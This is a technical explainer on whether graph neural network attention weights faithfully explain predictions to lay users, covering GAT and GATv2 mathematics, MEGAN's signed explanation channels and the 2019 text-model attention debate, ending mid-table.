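# Attention weights as explanations of graph neural network predictions, and whether lay users can check them

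## How graph attention weights are computed and shown to users

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from a set of items and the links between them. Chemists use GNNs on molecules, where the items are atoms and the links are bonds. Recruitment sites and online shops use them to recommend jobs and products. Many GNNs compute an attention weight for each link, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much information passes along it. Because the model already computes these weights for every prediction, developers often display them as an explanation, using thicker lines or longer bars for higher weights, or a sentence about the link with the highest weight.

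Such a display is worth showing only if the weights reflect what the model did and the person looking at them benefits from seeing them. That person is usually a lay user, someone without training in AI who may still know a great deal about hiring or chemistry. Few studies have shown graph attention weights to lay users, so much of the evidence has to come from studies of other kinds of models, explanations, or readers.

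### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes (the items) and edges (the links). In *Creating Healthy Friction*, for example, Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2024) built a job recommender on a graph made from the records of Zhaopin, a Chinese recruitment site. They turned each feature value into a node and each feature type into an edge, so a candidate whose current industry is transport has a "works in industry" edge to a transport node. The whole graph had over 280,000 nodes and nearly 1.6 million edges. A candidate and a vacancy with no direct link can connect through a skill they share, or through another person with that skill who once held the job.

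In a small made-up piece of the graph, a vacancy for a warehouse planner has edges to two nodes, the skill "stock control" and the industry "transport". A candidate also has an edge to "stock control". Every node starts with a list of numbers, called its features, that describes it.

A GNN layer updates all the nodes at once through message passing, which has three steps that Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, call message, aggregate and update. The model first computes a message for each edge from the numbers at its two ends and the type of relation. Each node then pools the messages from its neighbours, for instance by adding them up, and combines the result with its old numbers to get new ones. Each layer moves information along one edge. After the first layer, the stock control node has information about the candidate. After the second, the vacancy node does too,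 because it has taken in the updated numbers from stock control. After the last layer, the model turns the final numbers into an output, such as a matching score.

### The attention step

In a plain GNN the pooling treats neighbours by a fixed rule, such as an equal share for each. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, let the model work out the shares from the features. One layer of their graph attention network (GAT) does the following for a node i:

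1. It multiplies the features h of every node by the same learned matrix W.
2. It scores each neighbour j, and also i itself. It places the transformed features of i and j end to end, multiplies them by a learned vector a, and passes the result through LeakyReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones to a fifth: eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU(aᵀ[Whᵢ ‖ Whⱼ]).
3. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function: αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ), where k runs over the neighbours of i and i itself.
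4. It adds up the transformed features in proportion to the weights and applies a nonlinear function σ: hᵢ′ = σ(Σⱼ αᵢⱼWhⱼ).

Suppose the vacancy node has raw scores of 2 for stock control, 1 for transport and 0 for itself. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A node's incoming weights always sum to 1, so one can rise only if another falls.

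Suppose each message is a single number, with 2 from stock control, −1 from transport and 1 from the vacancy itself. The weighted sum is then about 1.2, ignoring σ. Transport's negative message lowers the sum, even though its weight, like every attention weight, is positive.

Training adjusts W and a to make the predictions more accurate. No part of it rewards weights that explain well.

A GAT layer runs this procedure several times in parallel. Each run, called a head, has its own W and a. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end, or averages them if it is the last layer. The model that Veličković and colleagues trained on Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers and their citations, had eight heads in its first layer and one in its second, so each citation has nine weights in each direction, or eighteen in total. Their three-layer model of protein interactions had four, four and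 six heads, so each interaction has fourteen weights in each direction.

"Graph Attention Networks" also reports a test of the protein model with every neighbour weighted equally. The model scored 0.934 on the F1 measure, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.973 with learned weights. Learned weights therefore helped, but on this dataset the model achieved most of its score without them, so a display that presents them as the reason for a prediction may overstate their role.

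Graph transformers, a related family, let each node receive messages from every other node, not only its neighbors. In *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) explain that each run of the model produces one table of weights for each head in each layer. When they allowed attention between all pairs of nodes, the learned pattern tended not to correlate with the original graph. A drawing of the original edges would therefore leave out many of the connections such a model had weighted.

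Little of this is common knowledge. In *GNN 101*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe reviewing 17 courses, tutorials and videos on GNNs while designing a teaching tool for beginners. Fifteen relied on formulas, 13 covered the weighting of neighbours, and only 4 visualised real data. A recruiter who sees a thick line on a screen has probably never seen an explanation of what the thickness measures.

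### From many weights to one picture

A screen showing eighteen attention weights per link would be unreadable, so someone has to summarize them, and there is no agreed way to do that.

The weights are usually combined across attention heads first. For their picture of Cora, Veličković and colleagues summed the weights over the eight first-layer heads and over both directions, and set the line thickness to the total. The picture therefore leaves out the second layer, any disagreement between heads, and which paper drew on which. They left the interpretation of the weights to future work. El and colleagues average the heads, on the grounds that the heads in their small test models correlated positively, though only weakly in some of them. By default, the widely used software library PyTorch Geometric instead takes the maximum, first over heads and then over layers (*Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.attention_explainer*).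 The choice can matter a lot. If one head gives an edge 0.95 and the other seven give it 0.01, the maximum is 0.95 and the average is about 0.13, so the same edge could be drawn as a thick line or a thin one. Taking the maximum also means that a node's incoming weights may no longer sum to 1.

Weights are harder to combine across layers, because the same edge plays a different role in each. Ying and colleagues averaged over layers when they used attention as a baseline for their own method, because it is not obvious which weight to use when a direct neighbour can also be a neighbour's neighbour. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) used the same average. Averaging ignores the order of the layers, even though a weight in the last layer acts directly on the node whose prediction the user is asking about, while a weight in the first layer acts on information that later weights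 may shrink.

Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, give an example from an artificial dataset about the spread of an infection. In a prediction about node 27, the edge from node 40 to node 27 had a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. The average across layers is 0.575 and the maximum is 0.9. Shin and colleagues instead add up the contributions from every route by which the edge feeds the prediction. The edge contributes 0.25 in the second layer. Its first-layer contribution is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, because the information must then pass through node 27's link to itself, which has a weight of 0.25. The total is 0.475.

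That total is an edge attribution, a score for how important an edge is to one particular prediction. Raw weights are not edge attributions because, as Ying and colleagues point out, they are the same whichever node's prediction is being explained, even though an edge may be essential for one node's label and irrelevant to another's.

El and colleagues also combine the layers by multiplying their tables of weights. If the vacancy's weight on stock control is 0.67 in the second layer and stock control's weight on the candidate is 0.5 in the first, that route adds about 0.34 to the vacancy's combined weight on the candidate. Other routes add to the same figure, so the user can no longer see which intermediate node carried the information. A recruiter would probably be most interested in that node, for example whether it was a skill or a home town.

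Some displays show attention per node instead of per edge. Schellingerhout and colleagues made a bar chart by summing the incoming attention for each node. This loses the connections, so users cannot tell from a tall bar for "transport" whether the word describes the candidate, the vacancy or a third person. With the full set of edges from a single GAT head, the weights coming into any node also sum to 1, so every bar would be equally tall. The bars can differ only if the display has dropped some edges or rescaled the weights, or if "incoming" means the weights that other nodes assign to this one, in which case nodes with many neighbours tend to have taller bars.

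Explanations normally omit some edges. The job recommender's default view showed only the three paths with the highest attention, and PyTorch Geometric lets developers keep either the top few scores or everything above a threshold. Users can't see what falls below the cutoff, so they can't tell whether the fourth path was nearly as strong as the third.

What remains is usually drawn as a node-link diagram, with nodes as points and edges as lines. Users are meant to read a higher attention value as greater importance and influence, which is how *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) interprets it for teams of agents that communicate over a graph.

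Some systems present attention weights as generated text, which is less precise than showing the numbers. In an example from *KGAT* (2019), a recommender for books among other things, the path with the highest attention score becomes a sentence saying that the system recommends *The Last Colony* because the customer chose *Old Man's War*, by the same author. Another path in the example ran through "English" as the original language, which the paper concedes is too general to make a good explanation. Schellingerhout and colleagues passed the weighted paths to ChatGPT, which turned the weights into phrases like "somewhat important". A reader cannot recover 0.24 from a phrase like that, or tell it from 0.30. *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded LLM Explanations with Multigraph Attention* describes a system for Yelp reviews that gives a constrained text generator the neighbour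 importances and feature relevances the model used at prediction time. The text is therefore based on the right numbers, though a sentence still includes fewer of them than the model used.

### Other numbers that look the same on screen

The thickness of an edge in a graph display can represent something other than attention. *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Habibi, Baghershahi and colleagues, 2024) presents a graph of Chicago neighbourhoods in virtual reality, where the thickness and transparency of the edges show explanation weights from GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues. GNNExplainer is a post-hoc explainer, a separate procedure applied to an already trained model. "Importance coefficient" is a useful name for any such score on a node, edge or feature, whether it comes from attention or elsewhere.

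The main alternatives to attention measure different things. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as an edge's strength changes slightly. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) describes gradients as often noisy and prone to saturation, where the slope goes flat even though the input matters. Integrated gradients average the slope over a series of steps from a blank input to the real one. In *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, however, He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025) describe simple gradient maps as a consistently strong baseline that often beats more sophisticated methods. They discuss gradients alongside occlusion, which deletes an edge, reruns the model and records the difference. GNNExplainer learns a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each edge, by searching for a small set of edges that still yields the original prediction. A second mask does the same for node features,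 which attention weights leave out. He, Rafiey and colleagues show that under certain conditions the edge mask follows the sign of the gradient, moving towards 1 for edges that support the prediction and towards 0 for edges that oppose it. An edge that counts against the prediction then looks the same as one that has no effect. SHAP values are based on Shapley values from game theory, which average the change in the output when a component joins over all the orders in which the components could join. *MMP-Refer* (2026) lists SubgraphX as a method that scores whole pieces of a graph with Shapley values. Gradients, occlusion scores and SHAP values can be negative, unlike attention weights and GNNExplainer masks, but a display that uses only line thickness cannot show the sign.

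### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model actually used, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a person. It can have either quality without the other. Suppose a model matched the planner vacancy to the candidate mainly because both are in the same city. A faithful display would have a thick line through the city, which a recruiter might well find silly. The recruiter would find a display that falsely credited stock control more convincing.

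People also read their own expectations into an explanation. Schellingerhout and colleagues sometimes showed participants made-up weights, and participants still named work experience as the model's main argument when the display gave it below-average importance. Asking users whether an explanation seems right therefore does not show that it is faithful.

Comparing an attention explanation with a known answer does not quite establish that the explanation is faithful to the model. Ying and colleagues built graphs containing small house-shaped groups of nodes, where a node's place in the house determines its label. The edges of the house are then the ground-truth explanation, the part of the graph known in advance to determine the label. But a model can reach the right label from some other clue, and a faithful explanation should then leave out the house. PyTorch Geometric has separate settings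 for explaining the "model" and the "phenomenon", and its attention explainer accepts only "model".

### What "checking" can mean

When people say that an explanation lets users check a model, they may mean any of three things.

Checking an explanation may mean checking that the display matches the model. This requires running the model again, for example without the stock control edge, to see whether the score changes as you would expect from the thick line. Researchers do this by computer, but a recruiter who has only the finished picture can't, however clear the picture is.

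Checking may also mean confirming that the prediction is right, which requires knowledge of the subject and access to the facts. For example, a recruiter sees that a match rests on stock control, opens the CV and finds that the candidate last did that work in 2009. *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations* (2023), an earlier study by the Maastricht team behind the job recommender, referred to this kind of checking when it described users who could "quickly verify and scrutinize recommendations". An unfaithful display can still help here if it leads the user to look up a relevant fact. Habibi and colleagues imagine a medical expert who spots an absurd chemical bond in the explanation of a drug prediction and reports it to the developers. The report would be useful, but the expert could not tell from the picture whether the model had relied on the bond or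 the explainer had wrongly highlighted it.

The remaining meaning is that the user can predict what the model will do. Researchers test this by forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output. Habibi and colleagues include a similar question in their list of things an explanation should support, the "what if" question of how a specific change would alter the prediction.

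The warehouse vacancy shows how hard that can be even with perfectly accurate weights. Its sum was 1.2, and stock control had a weight of 0.67. If stock control is removed, the softmax redistributes its weight among the remaining neighbours. Transport goes from 0.24 to 0.73, the vacancy's own weight goes from 0.09 to 0.27, and the sum falls to about −0.46. A sensible user might instead guess that the sum would drop by two thirds, to 0.4, because stock control had about two thirds of the weight.

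## What the mathematics allows a weight to mean

The recruiter in the warehouse example misjudges the effect of removing stock control because the display shows only each neighbour's weight. The model multiplies that weight by a message to get the neighbour's contribution.

### Weight and contribution

Suppose a node has two neighbours, and the model scores a class by adding up their weighted messages. The first neighbour has a weight of 0.7 and a message value of +0.1. The second has a weight of 0.3 and a message value of −2. They contribute 0.7 × 0.1 = +0.07 and 0.3 × −2 = −0.6, for a total of −0.53. If line thickness in a drawing is proportional to weight, the first neighbour's edge is more than twice as thick as the second's, but the second neighbour contributes over eight times as much and counts against the class.

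Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) show in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that this happens in BERT, a language model that uses the same kind of weighted sum. BERT tends to put high weights on separator tokens, the markers between passages of text. The higher the weight on a separator, the shorter the vector it multiplied tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the products stayed small. Kobayashi and colleagues propose measuring the length of the weighted vector instead. In the example above, the lengths would be 0.07 and 0.6, which puts the neighbours in the right order but loses the minus sign.

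What an attention weight means also depends on what the model does after the attention step. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) gives exact formulas for a text classifier with one attention layer followed by one linear layer. If the linear layer maps a word's message to zero, the word has no influence through that message, however high its weight.

Their formula for the gradient also reflects the fixed total of the weights, which means that raising one neighbour's raw score lowers the other neighbours' weights. When messages are single numbers, a slight rise in neighbour j's raw score changes the weighted sum at the rate αⱼ(mⱼ − m̄), where mⱼ is the neighbour's message and m̄ is the current sum. For the warehouse vacancy, with a sum of about 1.18, the rate is about +0.55 for stock control and −0.53 for transport. These rates are almost equal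 in size, although the weights are 0.67 and 0.24. The rate is zero for a neighbour whose message equals the current sum, and if every neighbour sends the same message, any set of weights gives the same result.

Weights still carry some meaning. With the messages held fixed, doubling a weight doubles the contribution of the message it multiplies. Lopardo and colleagues also note that the average attention weight in their model correlates with some gradient measures, but they warn that this may not hold in deeper models.

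### The missing sign

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether an input counted for or against a prediction, and averaging the heads or taking their maximum doesn't change this. Lopardo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sentiment classifier and a text containing the word "questionable". All the methods they compared marked the word as highly significant, but only gradient times input and LIME showed that it counted negatively. LIME is a post-hoc explainer that deletes words at random and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output.

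When a model has several possible outputs, it uses the same attention weight for all of them. A message might raise the score for "planner" and lower the score for "driver", but the line representing its weight has the same thickness whichever score the user is asking about.

### The number of neighbours

A weight of 0.25 is exactly average for a node with four neighbours, but five times the average of 0.05 for a node with twenty. Neighbour counts differ much more between real networks. *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2021) lists averages of 8.2 neighbours per node for one benchmark network and 597 for another. Equal weights would be about 0.12 in the first and 0.0017 in the second.

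The number of neighbours doesn't distort a comparison between two edges into the same node, but it can when a display puts edges into different nodes on one scale or applies one cutoff to all of them. A cutoff of 0.2 keeps all four edges into a node whose four neighbours have equal weights of 0.25, but drops an edge with a weight of 0.15 into a node with twenty neighbours, even though that weight is three times the node's average. A developer could correct for this by multiplying each weight by the receiving node's number of neighbours, which turns 0.25 into 1 and 0.15 into 3.

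### Why the original GAT gives every node the same ranking

Brody and colleagues proved that a head in the original GAT ranks the same set of neighbours in the same order for every node. A user who sees a thick line between a vacancy and a skill will probably assume that the skill matters to that vacancy in particular, but the head cannot rank the same skills differently for different vacancies.

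The proof is short. The learned vector a has one half that multiplies the asking node's features and another that multiplies the neighbour's, so the score splits into two separate terms:

eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU(qᵢ + sⱼ), where qᵢ = a₁ᵀWhᵢ and sⱼ = a₂ᵀWhⱼ.

LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order, so the neighbour with the highest sⱼ gets the highest weight, whatever the value of qᵢ.

Suppose stock control has s = 1 and transport has s = 0, and two vacancies link to both. The warehouse planner vacancy has q = 1, so its scores are 2 and 1. Leaving aside the vacancy's link to itself, the weights are 0.73 for stock control and 0.27 for transport. The lorry driver vacancy has q = −3, so its sums are −2 and −3. LeakyReLU shrinks them to −0.4 and −0.6, and the weights are 0.55 and 0.45. Changing q can bring the weights closer together, but no value of q gives transport the larger weight. If all the sums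 were positive, q would cancel out of the softmax and both vacancies would get the same weights.

Brody and colleagues call this static attention. They demonstrated the limitation with a small lookup task. One row of nodes holds letters paired with numbers, a second row holds only letters, and the model has to find the number that belongs to each letter in the second row. Each node in the second row therefore has to attend to a different neighbour. A GAT with one head failed to fit even the training examples. With eight heads it fitted them but did poorly on new ones.

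Their repair, GATv2, changes the order of operations:

eᵢⱼ = aᵀLeakyReLU(W[hᵢ ‖ hⱼ]).

In the original GAT, W and a are applied directly one after the other, so together they amount to a single linear step. GATv2 puts the nonlinear function between them, which lets the score depend on the combination of the two nodes. For example, it can compute |x + y| − |x − y|, where x describes the node being updated and y describes its neighbour. If the planner and stock control have the value +1, and the driver and transport have the value −1, each matching pair scores 2 and each mismatched pair scores −2. The planner then puts about 98% of its weight on stock control, and the driver puts about 98% on transport. GATv2 solved the lookup puzzle perfectly with one head.

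The theorem about static attention applies only to a single head in a single layer. Different heads can rank nodes differently, and each node flattens or sharpens each head's weights by a different amount, so the ranking by average weight can vary from node to node. The ranking can also change between layers because the features change. Even under a fixed ranking, two nodes with different neighbours can have different top-ranked neighbours. If some nodes are important to all the others, a fixed ranking is enough for the model. According to Brody and colleagues, Veličković confirmed that GAT was designed for datasets such as Cora, which may have had a ranking of this kind.

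GATv2 was more accurate than GAT across the 12 benchmarks, although models without attention beat both on some of them. GATv2 is more useful for explanation because its weights can reflect the particular pair of nodes. Each weight is still a positive share of an unseen message, and the theorem guarantees only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them.

### When attention can tell useful neighbours from useless ones

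Even a flexible score depends on the features it is computed from. In *Graph Attention Retrospective*, Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues (2023) asked when those features are good enough, using random graphs generated by the contextual stochastic block model. A coin toss puts each of n nodes into one of two classes. The node's features come from a bell curve with spread σ, centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other. Two nodes share an edge with probability p if they are in the same class and q if they are not. The graph neural network has to predict each node's class. If p is larger than q, edges within a class are the useful ones, so good attention should favour them.

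Fountoulakis and colleagues call the regime easy when the distance between the class centres is much larger than σ√(log n). For this regime, they built an attention score by hand, a scaled version of |x + y| − |x − y|, and proved that it separates edges within a class from edges between classes with a probability that approaches 1 as the graph grows. Each edge within a class gets a weight of about 2/(np), and the others get almost none.

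In a graph of 1,000 nodes with p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, a typical node has about 250 neighbours in its own class and 50 in the other, so equal weights would be about 0.0033 each. Ideal attention raises the weights on the 250 useful edges only to 0.004. It mostly removes the other 50 edges, and a display of the few thickest lines would not show that.

In the easy regime, attention provably finds the useful edges. But a simple rule that uses each node's own features and ignores the graph also classifies every node correctly there, so the prediction doesn't need those edges.

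The meaning of a high weight also depends on the graph. When q is larger than p, the attention constructed by Fountoulakis and colleagues favours edges between the classes, because a node's neighbours then mostly belong to the other class, and the model can infer the node's own class from them. A thick line would join two nodes that the model considers different, but a lay user would very likely read it as a sign of similarity. Different weights can also produce the same correct predictions. With a much larger scaling factor, the same score can put most of a node's weight on its link to itself, which also classifies every node correctly under almost the same condition.

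The easy-regime theorem applies to the hand-built score, which is closely related to GATv2, but not to the original GAT. The original GAT's single-layer score cannot be high for both kinds of matching pair while also being low for both kinds of mismatched pair. In the paper's simulations, the original GAT failed to separate the edges even when the classes were far apart.

### When the weights become nearly uniform

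In the hard regime, the class centres are close together relative to the spread. Fountoulakis and colleagues proved that any attention mechanism that uses only the two nodes' features must misclassify at least 2Φc(κ)² of the edges between classes, where κ = μ/σ and Φc(κ) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds κ. This is about 5% of those edges when κ is 1 and about 19% when κ is 0.5. These are minimum error rates for the best possible attention mechanism, and a trained model may do worse.

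For the original GAT, they proved that if κ stays below a fixed bound, then for nearly every node, at least nine tenths of its neighbours in each class get weights of the order of 1 divided by the number of neighbours. Useful and useless edges therefore get similar weights, and the remaining differences mostly reflect noise in the features. A display that rescales the weights so that the highest one gets the thickest line would present that noise as a ranking.

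"Of the order of" is weaker than "equal to" because it allows a constant factor, as long as the factor doesn't grow with the graph. Weights of 0.03 and 0.10 among twenty neighbours would therefore not contradict the theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover the remaining tenth of the neighbours in each class, so a display limited to the top three edges, like the default view of the job recommender, could show only edges to those neighbours.

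Better attention weights would not always correct a wrong prediction. Fountoulakis and colleagues considered an attention function that identifies the useful edges without using the features. If the features carry too little signal, the model still misclassifies some nodes. A display of the weights could therefore show correctly which neighbours are useful even when the prediction is wrong.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to real data. The theorems cover a single attention layer that labels nodes in two classes, using features that follow a bell curve, whereas a job recommender predicts links. The proofs also require fairly dense graphs, with more than about 48 neighbours per node in a graph of 1,000 nodes, though Fountoulakis and colleagues expect similar results for sparser ones.

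*Graph Attention Retrospective* also reports tests on the citation datasets Cora, PubMed and CiteSeer and on a larger network of papers, with the same pattern. Weights were close to uniform when the classes overlapped and favoured edges within a class when they were far apart. But the paper describes setting the models' parameters by formula instead of training them, and using the true labels to move the class centres. The tests therefore show that the mechanism can operate on real networks, but not how often trained models end up in the hard regime. On the three smaller datasets, the weights within a class also varied about as much as 1 divided by the number of neighbours did, so neighbour counts alone may explain much of the difference between lines in a picture of the weights.

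Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial*, extended the analysis to several layers. They measure noise in the graph as (p + q)/(p − q), which grows as the two probabilities approach each other, and noise in the features as σ/μ. Attention improves classification when the graph is noisier than the features, but can make it worse than plain averaging when the features are noisier. In their model, stacking layers lowers the signal needed for perfect classification, which must exceed the order of √(log n)/∛n instead of √(log n). This is a large gain in accuracy, but the user then has to combine a separate set of weights from each layer.

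### MEGAN: separate masks for and against

Of these problems, the missing sign has the most direct fix. *MEGAN* (Teufel, Torresi and colleagues, 2022) presents a graph attention model that produces two explanations for a numerical prediction, one for what raises it and one for what lowers it. The motivating example is the solubility of molecules in water. Large carbon structures usually lower solubility and certain oxygen and nitrogen groups raise it, but a single set of importance coefficients highlights both in the same way.

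Each layer of MEGAN has one GATv2 head per explanation, or channel. A numerical prediction uses two channels, and a classification uses one per class. To score an edge in channel k, the model adds up that head's raw attention scores A over all L layers and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function:

Eₖ = sigmoid(A⁽¹,ᵏ⁾ + … + A⁽ᴸ,ᵏ⁾).

Scores taken from before the softmax do not have to add up to a fixed total across a node's neighbours. Ten edges into the same node can therefore all have a value of 0.9, and the values no longer depend automatically on the number of neighbours.

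MEGAN then gives each node a value in each channel by combining the values of the node's edges with an output computed from the node's final features. For each channel, it adds up the features of all the nodes, weighting each node by its value in that channel. It then joins these totals and feeds them to a final network, which makes the prediction. The masks are therefore part of the calculation, but not a complete record of it, because a node with a value of zero may already have passed information to its neighbours in earlier layers.

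So far nothing makes one channel stand for positive evidence and the other for negative. Teufel and colleagues add a second training task for that purpose, which they call explanation co-training. The model has to approximate the answer using only the sum of the node values in one channel. Graphs with a true value above a reference point, usually the training average, train the positive channel, and graphs below it train the negative one. If the reference is 0 and a graph's true value is 2, the node values in the positive channel should add up to about 2. The complete loss is

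L = L_prediction + γL_explanation + βL_sparsity,

where γ and β set the strength of the extra terms and the last term rewards masks that highlight few nodes.

The second task is an approximation. For example, a graph with one part worth +3 and another worth −1 has a true value of 2. The loss trains the positive channel toward 2, although the positive evidence is worth 3, and gives the negative channel no target for that graph. Teufel and colleagues acknowledge that the method treats prediction as counting substructures, which suits some problems better than others.

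The test of MEGAN used 5,000 random graphs with coloured nodes. Certain small patterns of mostly red nodes add a fixed amount to a graph's value, and patterns of mostly blue nodes subtract a fixed amount. These patterns are the ground-truth explanation. The scores below are AUC values, the probability that a randomly chosen node or edge from a true pattern ranks above one from outside it. Guessing would score 0.5.

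| Method | Channels | Trained on the true explanations? | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 1 | No | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| GNNExplainer | 1 | No | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| MEGAN | 1 | No | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| MEGAN | 1 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| MEGAN with co-training | 2 | No | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| MEGAN | 2 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The fifth row matters most in practice because true explanations are rarely available for training. Co-training recovered most of the patterns and sorted them by direction, but it did better on nodes than on edges, which a line-thickness display relies on. The one-channel and two-channel rows are not strictly comparable because the one-channel tests merged the red and blue patterns into a single target. The comparison also omits a GATv2 model's ordinary attention weights, so it does not show how much MEGAN improves on the display developers would otherwise use.

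Matching the patterns shows that the masks fit the data. To check whether they also fit the model, Teufel and colleagues switched off one channel at a time. Switching off the negative channel, for instance, should raise the prediction. On average, the output moved in the expected direction. This is better evidence of faithfulness than the AUC scores, but it tests a whole channel at once and doesn't confirm the weight of any single edge.

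On about 10,000 real molecules, the negative channel mostly highlighted large carbon structures and the positive channel oxygen and nitrogen groups, as a chemist would expect. A version trained on film reviews fit expectations less consistently. It marked "bad" as negative and "breathtaking" as positive, but it also marked "criminal" as negative and "director" as positive.

The labels on the channels can also be wrong. Teufel and colleagues occasionally saw evidence leak faintly into the opposite channel, and in rare cases the two channels swapped roles. A user looking at a swapped display would see reasons against a prediction presented as reasons for it, and nothing on the screen would reveal the error. The developer has to catch it by running the switch-off test after training. *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning* (Teufel and Friederich, 2024) adds that the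 original channels are strongly tied together because both draw on the same node features. The revised version, MEGAN2, gives each channel its own small network after the pooling step so that the two can develop separately.

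## Experiments on attention as explanation in language and image models

The mathematics shows that attention weights can mislead, but not how often they do in trained models. Researchers began measuring this in text models in 2019, and graph researchers who doubt attention-based explanations still cite those experiments.

### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested models that classify texts, answer questions, or judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most used a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions and produces a list of numbers for each word. A single attention layer then weighted the lists and added them up, much as a GAT head does with a node's neighbours, and a final layer turned the sum into a prediction.

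Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, words with high weights should also be important by other measures, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

To check the first expectation, they ranked the words in each text by attention, by gradient, and by the effect of deleting each word (leave-one-out). They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For the LSTM models, the average τ between attention and gradients was about 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. The average τ between attention and leave-one-out was slightly lower on the reviews and similar on the posts. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the average τ between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. They suspected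 that the LSTM caused the low agreement, because the numbers it computes for one word may contain information about all the others.

Jain and Wallace concede that gradients are not ground truth, and that the many irrelevant words in a text add noise to τ. But gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, which suggests that noise was not the only problem.

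To test the second expectation, they kept the rest of the model fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste" and the model gave a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Shuffling typically moved the score by 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For this review, they found weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same score. They found very different weights for a large share of the texts in most datasets.

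The clearest exception was a model trained to detect diabetes from hospital discharge notes. When it predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in such notes are enough to indicate the disease.

### Removing the inputs with the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding standard. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance, leaving aside the computation before that layer. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran the final part of the model to see whether its decision changed.

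Their main model classified reviews and questions by giving a weight to each sentence. Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, so the weights had some value. But on all four datasets, removing the highest-weighted sentence left the decision unchanged in roughly 86% to 91% of documents. One reason may be that documents repeat information. If several sentences in a question are obviously about sport, the model can still answer "sports" after one is removed.

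Serrano and Smith therefore also removed inputs one at a time from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Attention usually did better than a random order, but ranking by gradient did better still. In every model with an encoder that mixes information between words or sentences, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order was. Even with the better rankings, they often had to remove a large share of the inputs, which would make a very long explanation. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, in line with what Jain and Wallace found for their simple encoder.

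### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the conclusion that Jain and Wallace drew from the substitute weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose new weights for each text separately, so they never showed that any single model would produce them. A typical film review in the data had 179 words, all contributing to one score, so it is unsurprising that many patterns of weights give the same score. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false, because attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation".

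"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) proposed fairer tests, starting with whether the model needs attention at all. Each model was retrained with every word weighted equally. On two news datasets, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. Changing the attention weights of models trained on these datasets proves little, because the weights hardly affect performance. On the diabetes notes, however, equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706.

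They also trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights normally vary. The weights were fairly stable on short film-review sentences but varied a lot on notes without a diabetes diagnosis, which makes the substitute weights for those notes look less remarkable. This variation is still a problem for users, because the explanation they see depends partly on the random starting point the developer happened to use.

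Next they trained an adversary, a complete model with its own parameters, to match the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. This partly succeeded. On the longer film reviews, an adversary with clearly different attention weights reached an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. But the weights could not change nearly as much as Jain and Wallace's search had suggested before the predictions began to change too. The short film-review sentences were an exception, where attention could change almost freely.

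Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights were useful outside the model that produced them. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately and gave it fixed weights from different sources. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
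| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

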